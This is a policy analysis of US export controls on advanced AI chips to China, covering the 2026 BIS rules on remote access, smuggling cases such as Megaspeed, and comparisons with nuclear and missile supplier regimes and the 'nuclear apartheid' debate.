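An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If a company had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau, ten times what India could have bought under its ordinary three-year allocation.

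The cap only partly protects the American lead. It applies to each product separately, so a company that sells several qualifying chips can send China half as many of each. But newer chips don't qualify for sale to China, while American developers can buy them without limit. The policy therefore keeps China behind in both the number and the quality of its chips, much as the tiers would have kept middle-tier companies about a generation behind.

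The remaining conditions concern the chips and their users. An independent US-headquartered laboratory must conduct tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips over the internet. The exporter must also list any remote users that are based in, or owned by companies from, China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

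The testing requirement also helps the government collect money. Trump said in December 2025 that the United States would take 25 per cent of H200 sales to China, but American law does not allow fees for export licences. Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so sending them to an American laboratory means importing them first. Alongside the new policy, the United States raised tariffs on chips covered by the same performance limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

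Oddly, the policy is stricter on Chinese companies' data centres abroad than on those in China. If a Chinese company wants H200s from the United States for Shanghai, BIS will consider the application on its merits, but the presumption of denial still applies if the same company wants them for its own data centre in Malaysia. BIS did not explain the difference. Officials may have wanted to approve a limited, taxed trade with China without opening other routes where shipments would be harder to count.

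### The guidance of May 2026

The licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad had become uncertain. BIS introduced it in 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule then made it part of a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters could argue that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could now buy without a licence.

BIS rejected this reading in guidance dated 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the license requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. "D:5" is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The law firm advised exporters to find out who ultimately owned each buyer.

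Until further notice, the guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing chips that were already running, as long as they otherwise followed the export rules. A year of uncertainty had evidently made it awkward to treat every past shipment as a violation.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule that replaced the tiers, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 19 November 2026. It took effect the same day, with a 60-day comment period. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official term.

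The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen this before. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports of smuggling, including some about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies wrongdoing. Officials released the text on 16 November, the day Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

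#### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restored the older licence requirement for arms-embargoed countries and two other groups, which include the Gulf states and much of Central Asia.

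Under the tiers, BIS required a country to qualify for easy access, whereas this test exempts a country from the licence requirement unless officials see a particular risk in it. Most former middle-tier countries pass, including Poland, Switzerland and India. Membership of a supplier club again counts for little, since Brazil belongs to both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime, while the other four belong to no club.

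The new requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters in the United States or an American parent company. According to Stan, companies using this exclusion must file monthly reports. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company each want 10,000 H100s for neighbouring data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Microsoft's supplier can ship them without a licence, but the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for one. A supplier to a Japanese or French company would also need a licence, although the tiers would have let that company seek the same universal status as an American one.

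The new rule also omits the percentage limits on how American cloud companies spread their chips among countries. BIS has some reason to trust American companies more, because it can investigate and punish them more easily. But the exclusion gives them a commercial advantage over local competitors in all five countries.

#### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, American export rules mostly did not cover remote use. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). These decisions created the rental loophole that the AI Diffusion Rule would have only partly closed.

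The new rule controls shipments of the chips according to their end use, without redefining renting as an export. A supplier needs a licence to ship the chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau, including companies whose ultimate parent is there.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP:

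12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100-equivalents

For Nvidia's GB200, which has a TPP of about 40,000, the limit is 300 chips, or just over four of the large cabinets Nvidia sells them in. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old control on model weights, would take more than ten years on 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed. The limit therefore leaves room for ordinary business use but is far too low for training a leading model.

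A company cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings that work as one system. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which share work and copy data between them. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100-equivalents from each of several unconnected companies, but it would be hard to train one large model on chips that cannot exchange data quickly.

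The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

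The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. A Chinese social media company can keep using rented chips for this, but it needs a licence to train a language model on the same number of chips. BIS said recommender systems do not pose the same threat. The exemption may be hard to check, because the same chips can do both jobs and the operator may not see what its customer is running.

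BIS will decide on applications from these data centres case by case. A Chinese company that wants a large number of H200s therefore faces three different policies:

| What the Chinese company wants to do | How BIS treats the application |
|---|---|
| Buy them from the United States for a data centre in China | Case by case, within the cap of half of US shipments |
| Buy them for its own data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
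| Rent them in another company's data centre in Malaysia | Case by case, if the total exceeds 12 million TPP |

#### What BIS kept and what it removed

The rule formally repealed the country tiers, their limits and the control on closed model weights. A company can now send the weights of a large model to India without the licence that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required.

BIS dropped the tiers but kept two parts of the old rule. The first is the licence exception that lets companies receive chips in order to develop, manufacture or store them. The second is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which had made the tiers possible. Almost all of Nvidia's best chips come from Taiwan, and without this scope some of them could go from there to Malaysia without falling under American law.

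The rule also made it harder for designers in the affected countries to have their chips made. A chip factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless certain evidence shows otherwise. BIS now accepts fewer kinds of evidence if the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore that designs an advanced chip for a purpose other than AI may therefore face more checks than before, even if it never buys an Nvidia chip.

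### Access for four countries compared

All four countries in the table were in the middle tier, so they would have had the same limits under the AI Diffusion Rule. The table is for a buyer that has no Chinese owner and wants 10,000 H100s for a data centre that does not serve Chinese companies.

| Country | Local buyer before the tiers | Local buyer under the tiers (never enforced) | Local buyer since 19 November 2026 | American buyer since 19 November 2026 |
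|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | No licence | Licence within the country's allocation, or national validated status | No licence | No licence |
| India | No licence | The same | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia | No licence | The same | Licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| UAE | Licence | The same | Licence | Licence |

Poland and India are back where they were before January 2025. Formally, the UAE is too, but its new agreement with Washington should make approvals easier. Malaysia is worse off than before the tiers. It may also be worse off than it would have been under them, because a Malaysian company with validated status could have counted on a published number of chips and now has to wait for a decision on each application. But the new rule sets no maximum for Malaysia, so officials could approve more than the tiers would have allowed.

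The new system treats most countries more equally than the tiers did, and its reason for treating some differently is clearer. It is also less predictable, because a government outside the five cannot be sure how much smuggling would put it on the list. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

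### Responses from the countries affected

Singapore's ministries for digital development and for trade said on 17 November that they were studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They defended Singapore as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in San Francisco that day and called for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to Ng's *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (2026).

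Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and did not want the country to become a hub for re-exporting American goods to China. Thai officials would look more closely at data centres in particular. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports both responses.

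Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exporting American AI chips in July 2025. On 13 November 2026, three days before Washington released the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether companies had sent imported chips abroad and, if so, whether they had done it legally. These steps did not keep Malaysia off the list. Other governments may conclude that Washington will give them little credit for controls unless they can show that they enforce them.

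None of the governments quoted here threatened to retaliate or to buy Chinese chips instead. They have strong reasons to cooperate because their data-centre industries depend on American chips and they could face further penalties under the rule. Singapore quickly turned to negotiation, and by 18 November it had agreed with the United States to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

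## Checking whether controls slow the spread

In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because officials believed that too many chips were reaching China through such countries. To judge whether a control works, one has to estimate what would have happened without it. Smuggling does not prove that a control has failed, because buyers who have to smuggle chips may get fewer of them, later and at a higher price. A country without nuclear weapons may never have wanted them, so controls are not necessarily the reason it has none.

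### What a fair test would compare

Suppose that 90 out of 100 countries never want nuclear weapons. The other ten try to build them, and six of those give up.

- Of all 100 countries, 96 per cent have no nuclear weapons.
- Of the ten that tried, 60 per cent have none.
- If three of the six would have given up anyway, because of the cost or a change of government, export controls stopped only three countries.

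Using the first figure means crediting the controls for 90 countries that may have had no interest in the bomb. But a count of three could be too low, because some of the 90 may have decided not to try when they saw that suppliers would refuse them, and such decisions rarely leave a record.

Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state must have both the willingness and the opportunity to acquire nuclear weapons. A state is willing only if it faces a grave threat and has no ally it can rely on for protection. Export controls reduce opportunity, so researchers who ignore alliances may credit the controls when a country gave up trying to get nuclear weapons because it felt safer.

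A country that has the opportunity to build a bomb does not necessarily build one either. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, notes that only a handful of countries have ever acquired the technology to make material for nuclear weapons, and that over five decades these countries have tended to delay or forgo building weapons. Japan, for example, has both enrichment and reprocessing technology but no bomb.

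A fair test also needs to allow for more than two results. Petrovics (2021) argues in *The Right Tool* that studies scoring a policy as either a success or a failure overlook the chance that it provokes a dangerous reaction. A refused buyer may give up, take longer, carry on unaffected or try harder. Delay is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody knows when the programme would have succeeded with free access to imports. Delay can still be valuable if the government changes or inspectors find the plant in the meantime.

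### Does nuclear help lead to the bomb?

Several political scientists have asked whether countries that received nuclear help were more likely to build weapons. If help makes no difference, refusing it should do little to slow the spread of weapons.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig studied sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapons design, weapons-usable material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. He found that this assistance was an important cause of proliferation. States that could produce nuclear weapons more easily, whether through foreign help or their own industry, were more likely to do so.

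Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that even training scientists or supplying ordinary reactors made the recipient country more likely to seek the bomb and eventually to get it. India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada, fits this finding.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts enrichment and reprocessing plants far more tightly than reactors. Its strictest rules cover the right exports if only sensitive assistance is dangerous. But if Fuhrmann is right, the reactors and training that members sell freely also carry a risk, though safeguards may reduce it.

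Neither result proves that the help caused the weapons programme, because suppliers do not choose their customers at random. In a related study of more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies. A country with powerful enemies is also more likely to want nuclear weapons. Researchers can adjust for known rivalries, but not for a government's private intention to build a bomb, which may be why it asked for help.

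Kroenig and other scholars soon challenged Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). A later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), took the opposite view of nuclear power. A power programme gives a country useful skills, but it also attracts outside attention and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

### Did the suppliers' cartel reduce proliferation?

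In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) studied competition among suppliers rather than help to individual buyers. She identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, using twenty archives and dozens of interviews.

Her theory is that buyers get looser conditions when they can play suppliers off against one another. A buyer who wants bids from four suppliers can choose them in 210 ways if there are ten suppliers, but in only five ways if there are five. Great powers can limit this competition by organising a cartel, which is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several powers are intense rivals.

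Gheorghe divides the years from 1945 to 2014 into three periods. The last two columns of the table are calculated from her figures.

| Period | State of the market | States that acquired the bomb | Years per new state | Years per new state, without the US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Competitive | 7 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 1975–1990 | Regulated | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1991–2014 | Tightly controlled | 1 | 24 | 24 |

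The totals fit the theory, but they are very small. Gheorghe does not list the United States or the United Kingdom among the countries whose weapons programmes drew on the nuclear market. If those two are excluded, countries acquired the bomb not much faster in the first period than in the second. Excluding all five recognised nuclear-weapon states makes the second period faster, since Israel and India acquired the bomb in the first 30 years, and South Africa and Pakistan in the next 16. In the theory's favour, South Africa and Pakistan had begun their work before the suppliers first met in London.

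The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and the United States put more pressure on allies that showed an interest in nuclear weapons. These changes could have slowed proliferation even if the suppliers had never agreed on controls.

Gheorghe's figures on trade are better evidence, because a supplier club acts directly on trade. Before 1975, suppliers sold enrichment and reprocessing plants largely without restriction. Sales of these plants then collapsed, and most of the remaining trade was in reactors under safeguards. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group clearly changed what they sold, but it is harder to say how many bombs this prevented.

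South Korea, one of Gheorghe's three case studies, shows why it is hard to tell whether supplier controls slow the spread. France agreed to sell it a reprocessing plant in 1975, but South Korea cancelled the purchase early the next year, after American officials made clear that the plant would endanger its relations with the United States, which protected it. The United States therefore stopped this sale mainly by pressuring the buyer.

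Gheorghe also describes a stricter cartel than the one that exists. In her theory, one member's objection is enough to stop a transfer, but Russia sold reactors to India, and China sold them to Pakistan, over other members' objections. The publisher's description of her later book, *Market of Doom*, presents Iraq as a latecomer that ran into disciplined suppliers. That is only partly true, because Iraq bought a lot of unlisted equipment before the Gulf War.

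### Centrifuges built without foreign help

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning tube that separates the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the heavier kind that makes up most natural uranium. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that even developing countries may now be able to build the basic 1960s design, because knowledge has spread and manufacturing tools have improved.

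According to MIT News, Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and found that today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped those programmes. He concludes that governments should pay more attention to why countries want nuclear weapons.

Kemp's argument that controls cannot stop a country from building centrifuges is strongest for a country with good engineers and plenty of time. But one working centrifuge is not enough, because a plant needs thousands of them to run together for months. The countries that caused the most alarm also chose to import much of the technology. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A government that could eventually build centrifuges alone may still buy them to save years of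 work, so controls could delay it even if they could not stop it.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, the European uranium enrichment consortium. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers. Pakistan then bought parts from companies in Europe and North America, often choosing items that no control list covered. Britain's controls on inverters made this harder, but by the mid-1980s Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade.

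In 1978, France had also withdrawn from a contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant. This closed off one source of plutonium, but Pakistan was already working on enriched uranium. The French decision would count as a success in a study of reprocessing sales alone, but as a failure, or at most a delay, in a study of Pakistan's whole programme.

Khan's network later sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It used companies in places such as Dubai and Malaysia, which did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's members could not make those governments refuse a sale or issue a denial notice, and they had no record of what the network's workshops produced.

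In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later. Intelligence work and the interception, rather than export licensing, exposed the network. The UN Security Council responded in 2004 by requiring every country to have export controls, so that traffickers could not move to a country without them.

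Khan's customers progressed slowly even with his help. Libya ordered enough equipment for a large plant but never got one running. Iran first bought from the network in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Both countries had other problems, including poor management, so controls were not the only cause of the delays. But their experience suggests that the skills to make and run centrifuges are as hard to obtain as the parts.

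*A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* criticises existing controls for ignoring how traffickers adapt, which leaves officials reacting to new methods instead of anticipating them. Governments may be more dangerous suppliers than private traffickers. A Carnegie summary (2010) of a discussion with Kroenig and another specialist, David Albright, calls states particularly worrisome because they have more resources and expertise and can undermine export controls. Khan had some of these advantages because he ran a state laboratory, although Pakistan's government denied approving his sales.

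### Missile programmes that stopped and continued

In the 1980s Argentina began developing the Condor II missile with money from Egypt and Iraq and technology from European companies. It was meant to carry about 500 kg roughly 1,000 km. After the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) was founded in 1987, the United States pressed European governments to stop the companies from supplying the project and pressed Argentina to end it. Argentina cancelled the missile in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993.

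The controls hurt the Condor II because Argentina could not easily replace the European technology. But Argentina was also short of money, and its new president, Carlos Menem, wanted better relations with Washington. A richer or more hostile government might have kept going, as North Korea did.

North Korea obtained Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt around 1980, took them apart and learned to make copies. The Scud was already an old and fairly simple design. By the late 1980s North Korea was selling its own version to Iran, and it later sold longer-range missiles to Iran and Pakistan. It tested its first intercontinental missiles in 2017. MTCR members had little to withhold from a country that could already make what it needed and traded little with them.

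Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, studied Russia, China and North Korea as suppliers of missiles and other weapons technology. He found that the usual controls had little effect on this trade, though in some cases they might slow a programme, raise its cost or stigmatise it. Russia's exports remained a concern even though it had joined the missile regime in 1995.

India's rocket programme gives a clearer measure of delay. In 1991 India agreed to buy rocket engines and the technology to make them from Russia. The engines burn very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, so they suit satellite launchers better than weapons. The United States imposed sanctions, and in 1993 Russia agreed to supply complete engines without the technology. India first launched a satellite with its own engine of this type in January 2014, more than 20 years after the original deal. India would have needed some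 of that time even with Russian help, and the delay mainly affected a civilian space programme.

### Smuggled chips

For AI chips, the most direct measure is how much computing power Chinese developers obtain despite the controls. They can get restricted chips through smuggling or rent them abroad, and renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four American criminal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. In another case, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

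Court cases cover only the smuggling that officials have discovered and think they can prove, so they give a minimum for the total amount. A rise in the number of cases could mean more smuggling or better enforcement. A reliable total would require counting the chips in Chinese data centres, which outsiders cannot do, or auditing where exported chips went.

### Megaspeed and rented access

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from renting. According to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* (2026), an offshore company owned by Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, spun Megaspeed off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and sold it to its current owner that November. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner the same month. In January 2024, Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to a unit of the Chinese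 technology company Alibaba, a kind of deal that Washington had historically allowed. Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia that June, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia.

Journalists later reviewed 110 internal records from 2024 and 2025 with a total value of about $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries, which give a rough idea of how much computing power the company tried to buy:

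- Two orders for H100 servers come to 3,450, and two for H200 servers come to 3,066. With eight chips in each, that is about 52,000 chips, and an H200 has the same computing power as an H100.
- Another order covers 249 "computing modules" of GB300 chips for $804 million, or about $3.2 million each. At that price, a module is probably a full cabinet of 72 chips. This would make about 17,900 chips, equal to some 68,000 H100s.

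The orders therefore total around 120,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a middle-tier country over three years. One agreement with the Alibaba unit covers 2,248 modules, the same as the number of servers in one of the H200 orders, which suggests that Megaspeed bought those servers for Alibaba.

The true amount could be much lower. The records include amendments and overlapping deals, and the reporters could not establish which orders suppliers had fulfilled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences.

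American officials suspect that some chips went to China. Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies linked to Megaspeed and its former head installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a site in Shanghai, according to The Business Times. Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no government had charged it by 5 December 2026.

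The legal difference between renting and smuggling matters to Megaspeed, but it matters less for measuring what the controls achieved. If Alibaba trained a model on H200s in Malaysia, it gained as much computing power as it would have from the same chips in Shanghai. American officials would still have had more control over the chips in Malaysia, because they could inspect them or order the owner to stop serving Alibaba.

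The case also shows how slowly enforcement can move. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month, and American officials inspected its site. Yet the large GB300 order is dated July 2025 in Megaspeed's records. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server maker with links to a blacklisted Chinese company, so Nvidia's decision may not have been enough to stop sales through other suppliers.

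In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It also added six other companies, including the Alibaba unit. Officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying action despite warnings from other agencies. Commerce had paused its own inquiry after the Justice Department, which was preparing a criminal case, asked for the file.

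### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Some developers of good Chinese models may have used chips that the controls were meant to keep from them, which would weaken the common argument that these models prove chip controls do not work. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot's success is evidence of weak enforcement rather than of a developer's ability to do without American chips.

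In late November, people familiar with Moonshot gave a rare estimate of how much foreign computing power matters to the company. They said Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to take a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12. Doubling the interval would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, and as much as six just before a new release. This assumes that each new model comes as close to the best American ones as before, which may be optimistic for a company with fewer chips.

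The estimate is a forecast from unnamed people that assumes a complete loss of access, but the November rule does not ban large rentals outright. The rule had been in force for only a week when the report appeared, so nobody could yet observe its effect.

Chip controls are also only one of the pressures on Chinese developers. Z.AI, another Chinese company, missed its planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The same person said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and linked this to export controls, the state of Chinese chips and the action against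 distillation. Attributing the whole gap to export controls would therefore exaggerate their effect.

Chinese developers have also found ways to get more from limited computing power. Z.AI says that a new design allows its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, to match models with two to three trillion. A company short of chips has a strong reason to look for such methods. But American developers can use similar ones on much larger clusters, so greater efficiency does not necessarily close the gap.

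### Does exclusion create rival suppliers?

Nvidia and other critics of the chip controls argue that exclusion helps Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money for research and more engineers who know how to use its chips. Eventually Huawei could supply other countries, and the United States would lose the sales and the ability to set conditions on them.

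Earlier controls give this argument some support. Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant after the United States tightened its terms for nuclear fuel in 1978. India now makes the rocket engines that Russia would not teach it to build, and sells satellite launches to foreign customers. North Korea and the Khan network became exporters outside the supplier clubs.

These cases do not show that exclusion was the main cause. North Korea would probably have wanted its own missiles anyway, and China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, years before the United States restricted AI chips. A fair test would compare an industry's actual growth with how quickly it would have grown if its customers had remained free to import.

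The United States has also restricted the machines needed to make chips. The chip controls increase demand for Huawei's products, but the equipment controls limit how many it can produce. American officials thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. By comparison, Megaspeed's listed orders alone come to about 70,000 Nvidia chips, many of them far more powerful than an H100. If the estimate of Huawei's output was roughly right, exclusion had not yet produced a rival that could replace Nvidia in China, let alone abroad. But the critics' argument is about what Huawei will be able to make in the 2030s, after a decade of guaranteed demand, and the 2025 estimate is little evidence about that.

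The US decision in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could eventually provide a better test. If exclusion was driving Huawei's growth, Chinese companies should order fewer Huawei chips once they can get H200s. The test would still be imperfect, because the Chinese government can tell companies to buy domestic chips whatever the US allows.

### Where controls have worked best

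Controls have had the most effect when only a few suppliers made an item, they agreed not to sell it, and the buyer could not easily copy it.

| Item and buyer | Few suppliers? | Hard to copy? | Did the suppliers agree? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants after 1975 | Yes | Yes, for most countries | Largely | Sales collapsed |
| Centrifuge parts for Pakistan | No | Less so, because Khan had the designs | Not at first | Pakistan built a plant |
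| Condor II technology for Argentina | Yes | Yes | Largely, after 1987 | Argentina cancelled the missile |
| Scud missiles for North Korea | No | No | No | North Korea made and exported them |
| Rocket engines for India | Yes | Yes | Yes, after 1993 | India took about 20 years to build its own |
| Advanced AI chips for China | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Chinese companies smuggled some and rented many more |

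Six well-known cases cannot prove a general rule, and other pressures contributed to several of the results. But it makes sense that both conditions would matter, because agreement among suppliers achieves little if the buyer can make the item at home, and even an item that is hard to copy is easy to get if one supplier will still sell it.

Agreement among suppliers is usually the least stable of these conditions. The number of suppliers and the difficulty of copying an item tend to change over years, but a government can change its export policy in a day. The United States, for example, moved from refusing H200 sales to China to considering them case by case.

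Buyers can also use AI chips without importing them, which they cannot do with reactors or missiles, so controls on shipping did not cover every way to use the chips.

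## Judging whether unequal rules are justified

A control that slows the spread of a dangerous technology can still treat countries unfairly. The members of a supplier club keep a technology they deny to others, and may do so for power and profit as well as safety. Excluded governments have objected to this for decades, most famously by comparing it with apartheid.

### The charge of nuclear apartheid

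India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later, Jaswant Singh (1998), then an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests to an American audience in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. In February, The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* had already applied the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to American sanctions on Pakistan.

Jaswant Singh argued that the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons because they believe deterrence works, and asked "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" On this argument, India has as much claim to the weapons as anyone if they make their owners safer, and the five should give theirs up if they do not. He said India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all, but not a rule that let five countries keep their weapons and denied them to the rest.

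Besides the five, he counted the countries that a nuclear power protects, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of NATO, and concluded that only Africa and southern Asia were left out. On this view, Germany is privileged even though it has no bomb, because it gives up much less by renouncing one than India would.

He also objected when the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which originally had a 25-year term, extended it indefinitely in 1995. In his view, the extension made five countries' arsenals legitimate forever.

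One difficulty with his argument is that it applies to every country with a dangerous neighbour. Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons two weeks after India, could have made the same case. The argument also contradicted years of Indian policy. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian recalled that the Indian government had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent", and argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved. Even someone who agrees that the system is unfair can think that more bombs are a poor remedy.

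Another reply is that South Africa imposed apartheid on people who could not refuse it, while the treaty binds only the countries that join. Nearly all of them joined without nuclear weapons, and they chose to extend it. Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute that choice partly to a belief that more nuclear-armed states would be bad for international security. Thomas Graham led the American effort to secure the extension, so he had reason to see it as a free choice. Jaswant Singh described it as forced. Consent to the treaty is a weaker defence of the clubs, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules determined what India could buy even though India had no vote on them.

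Analysts also disagree about India's motives. Jaswant Singh denied that the government had tested for electoral reasons, arguing that one simple device would have been enough to please voters. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* agrees that Indian leaders thought the weapons essential to security, but adds "a widespread public thirst for international recognition". If that is right, ranking countries can itself harm security, because a country may build a bomb partly to escape the lower rank. Other governments may have learned from India's later waiver and its seats in the missile regime and Wassenaar that this can succeed.

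### The right to peaceful technology

The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries, makes a narrower complaint. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives all parties a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and the movement argues that suppliers take back part of that right when they add conditions after countries have signed. It has long called for control arrangements that are transparent and open to every state.

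The same sentence of Article IV requires parties to exercise this right in conformity with their promises not to transfer or acquire nuclear weapons. The right to use nuclear energy does not include a right to buy a particular machine from a particular seller, although the treaty does commit parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says its members have refused listed dual-use items to few parties to the treaty.

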